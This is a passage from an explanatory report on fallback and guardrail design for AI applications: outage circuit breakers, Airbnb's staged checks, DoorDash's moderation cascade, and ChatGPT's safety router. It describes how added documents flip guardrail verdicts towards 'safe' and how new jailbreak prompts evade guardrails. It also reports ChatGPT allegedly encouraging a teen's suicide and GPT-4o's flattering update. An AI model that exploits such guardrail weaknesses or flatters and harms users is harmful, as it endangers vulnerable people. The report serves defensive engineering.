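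tianpan.co's *AI Fallback Design Is an Architecture Problem, Not an Afterthought* suggests opening the breaker after three consecutive failures. This works for a complete outage but can be too sensitive for a partial one. On 16 June, during the suspension, all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models had an error rate of around 10% for about 40 minutes, according to the incident record at Pulsetic (2026). If failures at that rate are independent, only one request in 1,000 fails three times, so two retries solve nearly all of the problem. But a busy application would see three consecutive failed calls about once in every 1,100 calls, and would abandon a service that was answering 90% of them. A threshold based on a share of recent calls, such as half of the last 100, avoids this.

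Retrying could not bring Fable 5 back after its suspension, so an application should have opened the circuit breaker at the first error that identified the model as unavailable. tokenmixai, in *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, advised developers to stop retrying, send difficult work to Claude Opus 4.8, and record both the model requested and the model that answered. Without that record, a developer might later mistake the change of model for a decline in Fable 5. The company behind the post sells access to many models, so it has an interest in promoting such switches, but the advice is sound.

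It also recommended returning to Fable 5 only after both Anthropic's status page and the developer's own test showed that the model was working. A single successful reply is weak evidence that it is. Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety classifier, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding more restricted than before. An application should therefore run its full set of tests before it returns to the main model.

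A silent quality loss triggers none of the five steps, because the circuit breaker counts errors and the loss produces none. A developer can partly fix this by having the breaker also open when a quality test fails.

### Whether the backup will be available

Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement for Fable 5, but it also had problems during the suspension. On 16 June it had error rates of around 10% for about two hours. It failed again that night for 42 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes errors across several Claude models on 23 June. Traffic diverted from Fable 5 may have contributed, but these sources do not establish that.

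A backup from the same provider worked better on 16 July, after Fable 5 had returned. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that the model's error rate averaged 1.4% over four and a half hours and peaked at 30.85%. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose one.

Using a rival company's model as a backup reduces the risk that both models fail at once but does not remove it. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). The article suggests that they may depend on some of the same cloud services, although the companies gave no clear cause. Users leaving one failed service could also have overloaded another. An application that must always respond therefore needs a fixed fallback behind its second model.

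### A separate prompt for the backup

Developers often give the backup model the main model's prompt. *The Fallback Model You Never Load-Tested*, from tianpan.co, argues that this is a mistake because developers have tuned both the prompt and the code that reads the answers to how the main model behaves. A backup model that is working normally may still break the application by putting a friendly introduction before its JSON.

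Tests of the same instructions on different models support this. Verma's format rules, Xie and colleagues' self-reminder, and the forceful wording that McCauley and colleagues tried all worked much better on some models than on others.

These results do not show how much of the gap a new prompt would close, because some models are less capable. About half of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies still failed with Verma's rewritten prompts.

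Developers can test the old prompt and a revised one on the backup model with the same questions, then compare the scores to see how much reusing the old prompt hurts their own application. The questions should cover output format, tool calls, refusals and long conversations, because other parts of the application depend on them.

Prompts also need retesting when the main model changes. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each new model because every model behaves slightly differently, and it wrote the April 2026 word limits for Opus 4.7, which is unusually verbose. But the limits also applied to Opus 4.6, which had the same 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and has told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model.

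A test before release can go out of date, so the backup should also handle a small share of real requests every day. This follows Gabrielson's advice at Amazon to keep the emergency path in constant use. Daily use reveals a broken parser or an expired password before an outage does, and it does little harm if the backup is good.

### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers also test their fallbacks by deliberately breaking parts of a system, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied it to agents carrying out 20 simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. A program checked the result, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat.

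Code that Gupta placed between the agents and their tools interfered with about 17.5% of tool calls. Depending on the fault, the agent received a timeout, a rate-limit error, incomplete or outdated data, or data in an unexpected format. One experiment tested some of these faults separately, with 80 runs for each row below.

| Fault | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
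| Incomplete responses only | 97.5% | 2 |
| A mixture of faults | 96.25% | 3 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 5 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits did the most damage, but they caused just two more failed runs than the mixture did, which could easily be chance. A real difference is plausible, though, because some agents abandoned a task after a rate-limit error when they could have tried again. Ordinary code can make those retries so that the model doesn't have to decide.

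ReliabilityBench reports that agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original task wording, and in 88.1% when Gupta paraphrased the instructions and added irrelevant details and corrections. tianpan.co wrongly attributes this drop to rate limits.

The paper's fault results are not entirely consistent either. In another analysis, faults at the same level reduced success by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent and 10 points for an agent that also reflected on its mistakes. Losses that large are hard to reconcile with the 96.25% success rate for mixed faults. The simple agent did recover more often, from 38 of 47 faults compared with 35 of 52 for the reflecting agent.

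ReliabilityBench used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models. It broke the agents' tools but kept the models available, so it measures how well an agent handles faulty tools, not how well an application changes models. A developer could adapt the method by blocking the main model in a test environment, then checking that the breaker opens, that the rest of the application accepts the backup's answers, and that traffic returns to the main model when the block ends.

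## A large conversational assistant with checks at three stages

Airbnb's customer-support assistant handles millions of conversations a month. It answers questions about company policy, offers buttons for actions such as cancelling a booking, and transfers some people to a human agent. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb rebuilt the assistant, with guardrails at three stages of each request and a fallback for when the model's planning fails.

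In the old version, one large model decided what to do and wrote the reply in a single pass. It could write that an agent would help without having decided to transfer the customer. In the new version, a large orchestrator model chooses tools and actions and decides whether to transfer the customer. A smaller generator model then writes the reply and cannot change those decisions.

### From the customer's message to the reply

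Suppose a guest writes, "I need to cancel my trip to Lisbon." The request goes through these steps:

1. Checks before planning. Classifiers look for safety problems, jailbreaks and inappropriate content, and check that the assistant may handle the request. If the message raises a safety problem, ordinary code sends the guest to a person, whatever the orchestrator would have decided.
2. Planning. The orchestrator has up to three steps. It might select the Lisbon booking, look up which actions are available for it, and then ask for a reply.
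3. Checks between tool calls. Code confirms that each call has the right format, that the tool is available for this request, and that the call fits with the earlier steps.
4. Writing. The generator receives the chosen action, the relevant help articles, the guest's data and any policy limits.
5. Checks after writing. Code confirms that the reply refers only to articles, data and actions from that material, and that any button is the one the orchestrator chose. Other checks cover the format and risky wording.

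Many of the later checks only compare identifiers, so ordinary code can do them exactly. If the orchestrator chose action 17 and the reply contains a button for action 23, the code rejects the button.

Airbnb uses models to decide whether a message describes a dangerous situation, because this takes judgment. It set its safety classifier to catch as many real cases as possible, accepting more false positives. This is reasonable when the fallback is a person, because a false positive takes some of an agent's time but the customer still gets help.

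The guardrails and the code that displays the reply took a median of 0.73 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for the whole response.

### When planning fails

Three triggers send a request to the fallback:

- Too many steps. The orchestrator reaches its limit without asking for a reply.
- An invalid tool call. For example, it leaves out the booking number.
- Inconsistent observations. For example, one tool returns the Lisbon booking as active and another returns it as cancelled.

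The assistant then switches to what Zhao and colleagues call "conservative generation", writing a cautious reply from the information it already has. If it had retrieved the cancellation policy, it could explain the policy to the guest. It must not invent an action or bypass the rule that sends safety cases to a person. The guest would probably get an explanation but no cancel button, and could still ask for a human agent.

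This fallback keeps more function than a fixed answer would, but a model still writes the reply, so the reply can still be wrong.

The system records what triggered each fallback and separates two kinds of failure. Timeouts and malformed tool results are infrastructure failures, which engineers have to fix. Policy failures occur when no action is permitted or the customer's situation is ambiguous, and the people who maintain the support rules handle those. If fallbacks doubled overnight, a combined count would not show which team should respond.

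Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the fallback runs or how often its replies solve the customer's problem, so its effect on the assistant's overall quality is unknown.

Airbnb also kept the old assistant available as a larger fallback while it introduced the new one. The system logs the orchestrator, the generator, the tool calls and the final checks separately, so staff can roll back any one of them on its own.

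### Which improvements came from the guardrails

Airbnb changed the prompts, the models' training and the serving software at about the same time as the design. To separate the effects, Zhao and colleagues replayed the same customer requests through both versions. They also gave the new version to a small share of real users, and the figures for offers of a human agent come from that test.

| Measure | Old | New | Main cause |
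|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that referred to an unavailable action | 2.14% | 0% | Fixed identifiers for actions, and a check on them |
| Share of selected bookings that were correct | 8.3% | 89.1% | A separate tool for selecting the booking |
| Replies that offered a human agent | 9.56% | 2.49% | A separate tool for transfers |
| Correctness score on a core test | 0.825 | 0.93 | Further training, on models Airbnb hosts itself |
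| Time within which the orchestrator finished 90% of calls | 3.87 s | 2.24 s | Faster serving software |

Only the first improvement is clearly due to a guardrail. The final check blocks any action that was not in the generator's material, so a rate of zero is almost guaranteed. The system logs the blocked attempts, but Zhao and colleagues do not publish the number, so it is unclear how many errors the check caught and how many the new design prevented.

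The check also doesn't detect when an available action is the wrong one. In the deployed version, 82.5% of the actions offered were correct, compared with 80.7% before, so about one in six was still wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "I need to change my trip". The assistant may apply the wrong policy instead of asking what the customer meant, even though every identifier in its reply is valid.

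Customer data has a similar problem. The share of replies that used or cited this data incorrectly rose from 0.12% to 6.19%. Some of these errors were minor, such as a correct summary of several facts that cited only one of them. In others, the generator supplied a value that was not in its material. The check confirms that a label such as "refund amount" is permitted but not that the amount is right.

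Although the new version is better at selecting bookings, it also selects them less readily, and its recall fell from 75.2% to 67.3%. In 6,945 cases where the old version showed a booking or listing and the new one selected none, the new version answered correctly only 48% of the time.

Offering a human agent less often does not seem to have left customers without help, because the share of users who reached a person barely changed (8.56% before and 8.20% after).

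Other classifiers checked for risky replies and found no significant difference between the versions. For example, both made false promises in 1.2% of replies. But the old version also had guardrails, so this does not compare assistants with and without them. For that, Airbnb would have to replay the same requests with individual checks turned off and count the bad replies that got through.

The data are private, and everyone who wrote the paper works for Airbnb. The paper does report results that count against the new version, including worse scores for style and repetition. It also reports that one development version passed its correctness tests but failed a risk test, which stopped Airbnb from releasing it more widely.

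### How retrieved documents change a verdict

Exact checks always give the same verdict on the same identifier, but irrelevant text can change the verdict of a guardrail that is itself a language model. This matters for assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*, tested five guardrail models: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models, which they prompted to act as guardrails. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once with the request alone and once with five related Wikipedia passages added. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same. They then repeated the test with about 54,000 answers to these requests, written by eight models, including the two GPT-oss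 models.

| | Checking requests | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped, on average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 flips labelled by hand |

Llama Guard 4 did worst on requests. Adding the passages changed 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them from right to wrong, so it missed about 19 more of every 100 harmful requests. Yet it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards when checking answers, so a developer has to test a guardrail at the stage where it will run.

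One retrieved passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When GPT-oss-20B checked answers, 12.4% of its verdicts flipped with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts. With five random passages, three of the models flipped less often on requests than with related passages, and the other two more often. She and colleagues conclude that even one irrelevant document substantially weakens a guardrail. This is plausible, but they did not measure it directly, because their single-document tests used related passages and their tests of irrelevant text used five passages.

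The passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless requests, many of which sounded dangerous, about 14% of verdicts flipped, and two-thirds of those flips corrected a false positive. Adding documents therefore has much the same effect as making the guardrail more lenient. A developer who tuned the guardrail on messages alone would get more false negatives than expected once the application added documents.

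She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced its flips by only about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The smaller GPT-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, and an application would have to fail open or fail closed on those messages. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips for all five models on answers and for three on requests. But for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests went from right to wrong.

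A simpler precaution is to check the request before adding any documents, as Airbnb's assistant does. When checking the answer, the application can give the guardrail the customer's original question without the documents. The documents then need their own check, because they could contain hidden instructions.

Guardrails are also weak against unfamiliar attacks. Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, and the one with the highest overall accuracy scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones.

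### Cheap models first at DoorDash

The delivery company DoorDash screens chat messages between customers and couriers for abuse. It has used rules, small classifiers and language models for this at different times. Its first system, from 2022, relied mainly on matching keywords, according to Customer Experience Dive. Pereira (2025), in *SafeChat*, an engineer at the company, describes a later version with three layers:

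1. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages. DoorDash set its threshold very low, so that it passed on anything slightly suspicious.
2. A fast, inexpensive language model examined the rest. By the end of this step, the system had cleared 99.8% of messages.
3. A slower and more precise language model scored the remaining 0.2% from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million examples and used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers. Pereira reports that the classifier handles 99.8% of messages by itself, mostly in under 300 milliseconds. The rest can take up to three seconds.

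In a later talk, also titled *SafeChat*, Pereira reports more than 4 million messages a day, of which under 10% reach the language model. At that volume, 10% would be about 400,000 messages a day, whereas 0.2% would be about 8,000. The two percentages may refer to different versions of the system.

The language model's scores determine how the system responds. The system censors a swear word but delivers the rest of the message. It blocks an insult entirely. After a threat, it also lets the recipient cancel the order free of charge. Most false positives therefore do little harm, because wrongly censoring a word is much less serious than wrongly cancelling an order.

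A sequence like this has a weakness that checks running side by side do not. At DoorDash, the language model never sees a message that the small classifier clears. If the classifier misses a share m₁ of abusive messages and the language model misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the total share missed is

M = m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

If two models in sequence each miss 10% of the abusive messages they see, the system misses 19% of abusive messages, compared with 1% for independent checks running side by side. The sequence produces fewer false positives because it blocks a message only if both models flag it. If each model wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages it sees, the system blocks 0.04% of them, compared with nearly 4% side by side.

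DoorDash ran into this weakness when its small classifier treated abusive abbreviations as safe, so the language model never checked them. The company found out only because cases reached its safety staff, and Pereira then retrained the classifier with more examples. A developer could find such gaps sooner by sending a random sample of cleared messages to the language model. At DoorDash, a sample of one in a thousand would be 4,000 messages a day.

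If DoorDash's servers fail, messages go to an outside moderation service instead of the classifier, which Pereira describes as slower but "better than nothing". A language model would be too expensive and slow as a substitute, because it would have to read every message.

DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity safety incidents fell by about 50% after it introduced SafeChat. Incident counts are more useful than a classifier's accuracy because they concern harm to people. But the figure comes from the company that built the system, and it compares incidents before and after the launch without a control group, so other changes could have contributed. Pereira gives no figure for how many harmless messages the system blocks.

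### Rules, classifiers and judges compared

Since September 2026, developers have had another option between small classifiers and language models used as judges. This option, called a decision model, reads a situation and a set of questions and returns choices, scores or probabilities without writing any text. The first to attract wide attention was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. It usually answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, according to company figures reported in *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026).

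*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with guardrails from the software company Red Hat on safety, cost and delay. These three should be measured together, because a check can easily improve on one by getting worse on another. Red Hat published the benchmark and offers the competing guardrails, so developers should repeat the comparison on their own messages before relying on the published results.

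*Jev-class models* (2026), from the little-known site Benchmark Heaven, covers more systems. It tested 21 of them on the same 534 decisions, which were not specifically about safety. On its 100-point scale for decision quality, a small classifier based on DeBERTa scored 54, Jev scored 90, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model on a low reasoning setting, scored 97.

| Kind of check | Delay | Cost | Main weakness |
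|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Usually milliseconds or less | Almost nothing per message | Miss wording that nobody anticipated |
| Small classifier | Mostly under 300 ms at DoorDash | Training and servers; less than $0.01 per 1,000 decisions for the DeBERTa model | Misses cases unlike its training data |
| Decision model | 70–500 ms for Jev | About $0.04 per 1,000 decisions | Needs a threshold suited to the task |
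| Language model as judge | 2–10 seconds at DoorDash | $0.24 per 1,000 decisions for GPT-5.6 Luna | Slower, and added text can change its verdict |

The delays come from different companies and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. According to documentation from Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, a judge adds 100 to 1,000 times as much delay as a text pattern but catches subtler attacks.

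Rules work well for exact checks, such as those for Airbnb's identifiers, but badly for abuse, because people can rephrase an insult in many ways. A set of rules may still be worth keeping alongside a model, because text patterns and judges tended to miss different cases in Yang's measurements on agent actions.

A judge also adds to the cost of every request it checks. Liu found in *Quantifying the Safety Tax* that checking both the request and the answer with a language model raised average use from 656 to 1,084 tokens per request, an increase of 65%. In uncertain cases, the judge sometimes answered "unsafe", so the application blocked harmless questions. DoorDash avoids this by asking for a score, which lets the application treat uncertain cases less strictly.

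The companies' own figures tend to make the savings look larger. TypeSafe advertised Jev as 444 times cheaper than the most capable language models. In Benchmark Heaven's test, Jev cost about a sixth as much as GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that scored higher. paddo (2026) also points out in *The Thirty-Cent Judge* that TypeSafe's launch tests measured how often Jev agreed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, not how often it was correct. If those models wrongly flag a harmless message and Jev does the same, the test counts it as a success.

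Falling prices have also weakened one of the arguments for DoorDash's design. At Benchmark Heaven's prices, checking 4 million messages a day would cost about $970 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $160 with Jev. If a small classifier first cleared 90% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $97. These figures are rough because chat messages may be shorter than the test's decisions. A large company could probably afford to check every message with a language model, so reducing delay may now be the stronger reason to put the small classifier first.

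### Where to set the threshold

A developer who puts a small model first has to decide which cases it passes on to the larger one. DoorDash sends a message to the language model when its classifier puts the probability of abuse above 0.5. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns that many people use 0.5 because it is the default, without checking whether it suits their task. A lower threshold is often better in a sequence like DoorDash's. It sends more harmless messages to the language model, but the model can still clear them, and no later step can catch an abusive message that the classifier has cleared.

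*Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, from Hamel's Blog, describes a method for choosing the threshold. The developer uses a large model to label about 500 cases, tries each of the small model's confidence values as the threshold, and picks the cheapest one that meets an accuracy target.

Choosing a guardrail's threshold from a random sample of messages works less well when the cases that matter are rare. If 2% of messages are abusive, a sample of 500 contains only about 10 of them, and a classifier that cleared every message would be 98% accurate. The developer also needs a few hundred messages that people have confirmed as abusive, and a separate limit on how many of those the small model may clear.

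## ChatGPT: switching models in sensitive conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicide. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline at first, but after many messages it may give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

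The following month, OpenAI began using a router to send some messages to a different model when a conversation showed signs of distress. OpenAI expected this model to respond better than the one the user had selected, whereas the backup model in an outage is usually a second choice.

### The lawsuit and the existing safeguards

OpenAI published its post on 26 August, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide earlier that year. The suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's side. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the suit also alleges that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety and that ChatGPT drew Adam away from people who could have supported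 him.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful answers in between, so the number of referrals does not settle the dispute. In late 2026, families were still pursuing several lawsuits in San Francisco over self-harm and suicide, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

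By August 2025, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to suggest hotlines. Classifiers blocked answers that broke the rules, and the app suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI said that the effects of the training could fade as a conversation grew, and that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious an answer was and let it through. Human reviewers handled threats to other people, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

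### How the router works

OpenAI announced the change on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Suppose a user has selected GPT-4o, the older model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn that April:

1. The user sends a message.
2. The router looks for signs of acute distress in the message and the conversation around it.
3. If it finds none, GPT-4o answers.
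4. If it finds some, another model answers, whichever model the user selected.
5. The router judges the next message separately, so GPT-4o may answer again.

At first, the other model was a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, which works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning models are slower, but OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

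This arrangement lasted about a month. On 3 October, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 Instant, the faster default model, with new training for conversations about distress. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that it handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, so the router began sending sensitive messages to Instant. The switch then mainly affected people who had selected an older model such as GPT-4o, since those already using Instant stayed on the same model.

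Judging each message separately keeps interruptions short, but it can miss a risk that builds slowly. OpenAI's August post describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. If that user later asked for a route to a distant city, the request would look ordinary by itself. Unless the router also used the earlier messages, the original model would answer.

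OpenAI has not published the router's threshold, or how many sensitive messages it misses and how many harmless ones it diverts.

### How OpenAI defines a bad answer

On 27 October, OpenAI published results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad answers in three areas:

- Psychosis and mania. A bad answer might agree with a delusion. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The good answer acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can do this and suggests people who could help.
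- Suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT should respond safely and direct the user to help, and should notice indirect signs of risk as well as explicit ones.
- Emotional reliance. A bad answer might encourage someone to replace friends with ChatGPT. In the example, a user prefers talking to AI, and the good answer encourages contact with other people.

An answer counts as bad if it does not fully comply with the guide, so the category can include both supportive answers with one omission and dangerous answers. OpenAI does not report the two separately.

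To measure the change, OpenAI estimated the rate of bad answers in real use, asked clinicians to grade answers in difficult conversations, and ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
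| Reduction in bad answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Reduction found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers the clinicians graded | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Automated score, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The reductions of 65% to 80% are relative, so 20% to 35% of the previous number of bad answers remained. If 10% of answers in these conversations had been bad, 2% to 3.5% would still be. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the remaining rate is unknown. In *ChatGPT*, heise online misread the reductions to mean that more than 20% of answers were still bad.

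The clinicians came from OpenAI's network of doctors and psychologists, some of whom had also written ideal answers for training. OpenAI does not report whether the clinicians knew which model had produced each answer they graded. It also omits the rates behind the percentages, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair". Two people who chose their verdicts by coin flip would agree 50% of the time. Random grading errors usually make two models look more alike, so this disagreement alone would not explain the improvement. But it does mean that clinicians would dispute many individual verdicts, and that a score such as 92% depends partly on whose judgment OpenAI wrote into the guide.

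OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from realistic scenarios in which its models were likely to fail. It estimates that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in this test, and reports that the October version stayed safer than its predecessor as conversations grew longer. The test directly addresses the problem from August, but OpenAI does not state in the post how many conversations the test contained or how long they were.

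### Retraining and routing

During the same period, OpenAI retrained its default model, rerouted sensitive messages, expanded access to hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the model update for the improvements in conversations involving psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. For those involving suicide and self-harm, it credits the new model and "additional safeguards" together. The figures from real use therefore do not isolate the effect of routing.

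OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a clearer estimate of the effect of retraining. It directly compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant and uses another model to grade the answers.

| Test | August score | October score | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
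| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

OpenAI created the first two tests for this update, using cases that its existing models handled badly. The new version improved less on the two self-harm tests, which already existed. That smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much retraining helps when the test was not written alongside it. On a separate test of short factual questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 46% to 44%.

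No published test appears to isolate routing. The clinicians' results come closest, because they compare GPT-4o with the model to which the router was sending GPT-4o users' sensitive messages. But the clinicians graded the models themselves, so their figures assume that every sensitive message reaches the better model. If the router detects only a share r of those messages, and the better model reduces bad answers by a share e, the overall reduction is

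R = r · e

If e is 52% for self-harm and the router detects 70% of sensitive messages, bad answers would fall by 36%. The real reduction could be smaller, because the messages the router misses are likely to be the subtle ones, which the original model may also handle worst.

To measure r and e together, OpenAI could replay saved conversations, including harmless ones, with the router on and off. Clinicians could then grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

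### Objections from users

Many people first learned of the router in late September, when they noticed answers from a model they had not selected. One complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes emotional and creative conversations in which some answers were labeled "GPT-5 used". The user wrote that the switch changed the tone and depth of the answers.

Users could not turn the router off or easily tell when it had switched models. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Paying customers objected most strongly, because access to particular models was part of what they paid for. Others felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Nield compares their experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children.

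There was also a dispute about what triggered a switch. OpenAI's announcement had mentioned "acute distress". On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley compared the router to the one that already sent hard questions to reasoning models. He said that each switch applied to a single message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

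This reply did not address the demand for an off switch. The offer to name the model is of limited use because a user has to send another message to ask which model wrote the last answer, and the router may send that message to a different model. A small label on each diverted answer would avoid this problem. The label could upset someone in distress, but it would probably do little harm if it showed only the model's name.

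The most detailed evidence of harmless messages being diverted comes from a user who writes as Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using data that the app received with each answer. Some answers came from an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Lex had given the chatbot the name Nexus, and one pair of messages asked it to condense an earlier answer:

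| Message | Model that answered |
|---|---|
| "Distil that last reply for me." | GPT-5, as selected |
| "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." | gpt-5-chat-safety |

Lex concludes that affection and the use of a name triggered the switch. That is possible, but the router also considers context and the messages came from different points in a conversation, so something earlier could have caused it. A fair test would send both messages many times after the same conversation. Lex's observations show that the router sometimes diverted messages with no sign of distress, but they come from one user and can't show how often it diverted harmless messages from other people.

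The Decoder reports that other users confirmed similar switches. Some also found a second hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to answer messages that might involve something illegal.

### Why many switches would be unnecessary

Sensitive messages are so rare that most switches would probably be false alarms, as with the guardrail for rare bad answers. OpenAI estimates that 500 in every million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A router that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would divert 450 sensitive messages and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 4% of the switches would be warranted. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, 31% of the switches would be warranted.

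OpenAI accepts some false positives in its measurements to find enough of the unsafe conversations. A router can often accept them too, because a good model still gives a useful answer when the switch was unnecessary.

The harm depends on how the replacement differs from the model the user chose. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that GPT-5 usually recognised a user's distress in its first sentence and then offered solutions, even to users who had explicitly asked for none. GPT-4.1 did this less. The comparison used a sample of only 30, and concrete advice may be the better response in a serious crisis, according to the study. Offering solutions could therefore help a user in danger but annoy one whom the router has diverted by mistake.

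*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. It ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 emotional conversations, five times each, and scored 2,100 answers. Empathy did not differ between the models. Users may have been reacting to changes in safety behaviour or style, but the study did not test the router, which sent messages to a model other than GPT-5-mini.

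### The system in late 2026

OpenAI has changed both the router and the models around it several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sensitive messages go to a reasoning model |
| 3 October 2025 | They go to GPT-5 Instant instead |
| 11 December 2025 | Free and Go users lose automatic switching to reasoning models |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 14 May 2026 | OpenAI describes notes that carry safety information between conversations |
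| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro users lose automatic switching for hard questions, but not for safety |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported the December change, and Storyboard18 (2025) concluded that the change had removed a safeguard for sensitive conversations. But free users who had Instant by default probably lost little, because OpenAI had already been sending messages from such conversations to Instant since October. OpenAI held that the newer GPT-5.2 Instant could handle these conversations itself.

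The September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* states that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this in October. By November, OpenAI had deleted the paragraph on automatic switching from that page, without announcing that safety switching had ended. Safety switching was therefore still in use in the autumn, but these pages do not explain what triggers it or which model takes over.

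Switches should also be less noticeable now. GPT-4o is gone, and in August 2026 OpenAI brought the tone of its Instant and Thinking modes closer together so that moving between them would not feel like changing models. This reduces the disruption from a wrong switch but makes switches harder to detect.

OpenAI has meanwhile given its models more information about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specialised model writes about serious warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user mentions suicide in one conversation and asks a related question in another, the note can show the model why the question might be dangerous.

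In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the May update improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%. OpenAI again reports the gains without starting rates. If they are relative, a 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

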